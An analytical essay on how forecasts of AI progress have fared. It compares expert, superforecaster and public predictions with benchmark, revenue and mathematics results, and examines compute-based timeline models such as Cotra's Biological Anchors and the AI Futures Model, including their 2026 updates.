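LEAP's forecasts of coding ability proved too low almost immediately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The exact score means little on a test that small, but a result five years early is hard to attribute to noise.

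Todd was more optimistic than most LEAP panelists about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecasts also lagged behind progress on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task an AI completes at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the experts' median forecast for the longest task at 80% success by the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

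The biggest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year.

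Earlier forecasts by AI researchers had looked better. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in Asterisk, graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judged the researchers' dates "just right" overall. But it found the 2022 survey less reliable because respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached.

### Who came closest

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favors his earlier view, but he also counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

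Todd's comparison does not show that company leaders are reliable on every question. Some of them predicted overall unemployment of 10–20% by 2030, while LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%. That question is still open, but so far Todd finds no large effect of AI on jobs or GDP, which is what most forecasters expected.

People outside the companies could also forecast benchmarks well. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its posts on X, forecast AI's progress during 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on several measures related to AI research:

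| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open. Even so, this self-selected group was much closer than LEAP's panel of credentialed experts, most of whom expected less than 32% a year later.

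The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, although these people were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else. Epoch AI suggests that many of them assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, when it grew about 4.8 times. Superforecasters also guessed too low for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

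### From short-run misses to AGI dates

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, perhaps their AGI dates are also too late. Suppose AI is advancing twice as fast as LEAP's experts assume. The 24 years from 2026 to their median date of 2050 would shrink to 12, and the date would become 2038. This adjustment works only if the experts based 2050 on how fast they expected AI to improve on measures like benchmarks, and if improvement on those measures is what AI still needs to reach AGI.

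Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks show about progress towards machines that can do every task, so a string of high scores could surprise neither man and change neither forecast. Benchmark problems are usually self-contained and come with quick, clear feedback, while a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

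The scores do little to help choose between long and short timelines. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made forecasts for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421, which reflects well on her judgement but doesn't test the long-range part of her compute model. The 2022 tournament showed no link between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about the risk of extinction by 2100. That finding concerns risk, not dates, but it is a reason not to assume that short-run accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts.

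Forecasters' success in predicting GDP and jobs counts somewhat in favour of later dates. If AI could already do most office work cheaply, it should eventually affect employment. But employers take time to adopt new tools, and LEAP's definition of AGI does not require adoption, so the lack of a visible effect on jobs is weak evidence about what AI can do.

The strongest evidence for earlier dates comes from revenue and open mathematical problems, because neither is a benchmark. Customers were paying far more for AI than even optimists had expected. Researchers also put a major mathematical result three decades away, and it came about 28 years early. That result was a real achievement of the kind AGI would have to be capable of. The error shows that a median date several decades away can be wrong by nearly the whole interval. It doesn't imply equally large errors in forecasts about managing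 a hospital or running a laboratory, because mathematics is unusual in that proofs can be checked.

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top human forecasters, and lately AI forecasters too, have underestimated its progress every year. Some experts he spoke to deny that there is a problem. They have a reasonable argument, since the same few models produced most of the surprises, and misses that share a cause are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. But the pattern goes back to the 2022 tournament, and a forecaster who has underestimated progress several years in a row has reason to correct for it at least partly.

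LEAP's panelists have raised their forecasts only slightly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute twice asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A more direct test will come in 2030, when a question from the 2022 tournament resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

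## Compute models: how they reach a date, and which inputs decide it

The arithmetic in a compute model is simple, so most of the disagreement is about the inputs. Cotra's Biological Anchors report got many of them roughly right in 2020, but its median date now looks about twenty years too late.

### From a brain to a date

Cotra started from GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, which took about 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Nobody knew how many FLOP human-level AI would need, so she estimated it from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

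The most direct anchors start from the computing power of the human brain. The AI must also be trained, and training takes more computation the further ahead it has to plan, so Cotra calculated separate requirements for planning over seconds, weeks or years. Another anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, more than 90% of it by nematode worms. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined them into one distribution of possible requirements.

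Cotra then projected three trends: how much companies would spend on training, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Their product is the growth in effective compute. The chance of transformative AI by a given year depends on how much of the spread of possible compute requirements falls below the effective compute projected for that year. She put the chance at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

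If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait in years is

T = log₁₀(R/E) / log₁₀(g)

where R is the requirement and E is the effective compute available at the start. In February 2026 Scott Alexander published a retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which describes the distance to be covered as twelve orders of magnitude. From GPT-3, that puts R near 10^35 FLOP. Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. At 3.6-fold growth, twelve orders of magnitude take about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth they take about 12.

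### The input she had studied least

Most of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 comes from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.3 each year, and it actually grew by a factor of about 3. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were close. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew.

Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual yearly growth in raw computation, before any gain from algorithms. If both uses of the number are right, Cotra's expected growth in raw computation was 3.6 divided by 1.3, or about 2.8. The formula then shows what correcting each input would have done:

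| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both as Cotra expected | 3.6 | 22 |
| Raw computation corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Constant growth is a simplification, since spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the calendar dates.

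Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest reached the original score of the 2012 model, AlexNet, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

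Cotra then lowered the rate from 1.7 to 1.3. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but not at reducing the compute needed to train transformative AI, because nobody had trained such a system. The argument was sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for a little under a third of her error about algorithms, and the rest comes from the paper's rate itself. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Progress is slower on tasks that have become easy, as matching a 2012 image classifier had, because researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains.

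Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for treating inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values. If Cotra had entered a range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given early dates more probability, even with the same central guess.

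### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the method could not work at all. He believed that the computation in a brain shows little about what an AI needs, and that some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant before the predicted date. His precedent was the AI scientist Hans Moravec, who used much the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. It didn't arrive by then, even though computers reached the power Moravec had projected two years ahead of his schedule, according to a wiki entry, *Katja Grace*. According to the same entry, his estimate for the brain was only about a hundred times lower than Cotra's.

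Cotra's possible answer is that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but overlooked the far larger amount needed to train one, which would explain why his forecast was wrong. But this omission became obvious only after his date had passed, and Cotra's model could have one too.

Alexander replies to Yudkowsky that no new approach has replaced the scaling of neural networks. The closest candidate is test-time compute, which since 2024 has let models improve their answers by calculating for longer before they respond. He thinks this change was too small to explain the model's error. Yudkowsky's defenders disagree, pointing out that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, something other than larger training runs must have produced much of the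 improvement. One reply is that long calculations soon cost more than hiring a person, so test-time compute can't replace training indefinitely.

Part of this dispute is over whether to label test-time compute as better algorithms, which would mean Cotra's framework survived, or as a new approach, which would mean Yudkowsky predicted it. Yudkowsky also had an argument that doesn't depend on the label. He said that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster in the meantime, so AI would arrive before Cotra's date whether or not deep learning was the quickest route. Alexander accepts that this reasoning was basically right.

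Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that their errors mattered little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The formula partly supports him. Overestimating the requirement a thousandfold delays the forecast date by about five years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and by about three at 10.7-fold. But if the forecast holds up because two implausible estimates cancel, that doesn't show that the method is sound, and Alexander says that luck is a possible explanation.

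The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model depended almost entirely on one assumption, that Moore's Law would keep making computation cheaper. Given enough decades, almost any requirement would become affordable. Alexander thinks this objection failed, because AI seems likely to reach human level before Moore's Law breaks down. But nostalgebraist also argued more broadly that one or two poorly supported inputs might determine the whole result, and mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms, which turned out to be the input that mattered, rested on a single paper.

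David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in 2020, objected to Cotra's use of a linear pool, which averages the anchors' probability distributions. He argued that the anchors are measurements of one quantity, so their distributions should be multiplied and rescaled. Suppose one anchor centres on 10^30 FLOP and another, equally uncertain, on 10^40. Averaging leaves half the probability around each value, while multiplying concentrates it around 10^35, which may be unlikely under either anchor.

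The usual reply is that the anchors are rival hypotheses. If the first transformative AI needs a planning horizon of seconds, it doesn't also need one of years, so multiplying the two curves would describe an AI that nobody proposed. This seems right for the planning horizons. Roodman's objection is stronger for the comparison with evolution, because evolution and individual learning both helped produce the human mind. He suggested a single model in which training one network corresponds to an animal's learning and the search for better designs corresponds to evolution. Forecasters would then have to judge how much searching the designers must do, instead of how much weight to give each anchor.

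### Repairing a model with hindsight

Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. It added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025 and its projections for the next few years. With those numbers in place of Davidson's, the model gives about 2030.

This repair is the best evidence for a common argument in favour of compute models, which is that people can find and fix their errors. Nobody can correct the 2016 survey of AI researchers this way, because its answers contain no growth rate to check against later data.

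But the correction needed five years of data that Cotra did not have, so it doesn't show that anyone using the model in 2020 would have forecast 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that the corrected date "matches the current vibes", but agreement with prevailing opinion is weak confirmation, because people tend to stop looking for errors in a model once its answer seems right.

Crox's numbers also correct only the supply of effective compute. The amount required is still a guess, and will remain one until somebody builds the AI in question. If the true requirement is a million times higher than the model assumes, the date is almost six years later, even with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year.

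Some of the criticism came early. Nostalgebraist had questioned the evidence on algorithms, and Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, had predicted faster progress than she assumed. Cotra expected many readers to want to change that input, and some to assume faster progress than she did. Her openness helped people find the weak point before the outcome was known, but it didn't help them work out how much to change the input.

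### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, maintains the most prominent current successor, the AI Futures Model. It keeps the idea of effective compute but drops the comparison with brains. It estimates how much effective compute would produce an "automated coder", defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

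In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe three ways to set that amount. One extends METR's time horizons until they reach the length of task an automated coder would have to manage. Another extends the revenue of AI companies. Their favourite extends coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes those companies' software engineers. Each author weights the three methods, and the model combines them.

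They also give a simplified version based on uplift alone. It assumes that the gain above normal speed (the uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate:

T = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is the uplift now, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

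| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| The doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The least certain input here is how much AI already helps programmers, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to fourfold. METR thinks its own figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join its study. The Anthropic figure comes from asking employees, who may overestimate, so this part of a compute model depends on a survey.

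Other inputs are openly matters of judgement. Kokotajlo chose five months although the Anthropic surveys implied about 3.6, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that uplift was growing more slowly. Earlier in the year he had cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes that change to how impressive he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This is a reasonable response to evidence, but it is the same kind of judgement that a survey participant or a Metaculus forecaster makes.

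This leaves room for a wide range of dates in the authors' overall forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The three methods for setting the requirement gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

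The group's earlier work had been criticized for giving dates that were too early, the opposite of the complaint about Cotra's work. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal attacked the model behind the original scenario, and Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

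### The November 2026 forecast

Then METR estimated that research at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

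The authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about the inputs. Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. For the full model, they kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up from AI had reached 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Such futures were very unlikely under the model, so this date depends on a small and extreme part of its range. The date is later if the simulations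 must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

The 35–65% is the authors' judgement after considering all these results. The evidence that moved them most also involves a good deal of judgement. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and its public report omits its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explained why a doubling of overall progress matters so much. She now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Effective compute depends on both algorithms and raw computation. If raw computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so output depends on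 the square root of each. With the same experiments, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate of the necessary speed-up in labour to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

If that acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her own forecasts in January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, were more cautious. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year and a 5% chance that AI would beat the leading human experts in every field. She also expected a METR time horizon of 24 hours by December. By March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she had raised that forecast to over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). She kept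 the 10% for automated research but thought it much more likely within three to five years. In August, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson similarly calls METR's findings strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI is already speeding up research more than he had realised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the findings point to shorter timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and that others are only now accepting evidence they should have accepted months ago.

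With dates this close, the choice of milestone matters more than it did in 2020. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait. Ege Erdil's forecasts also depend on the milestone. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.
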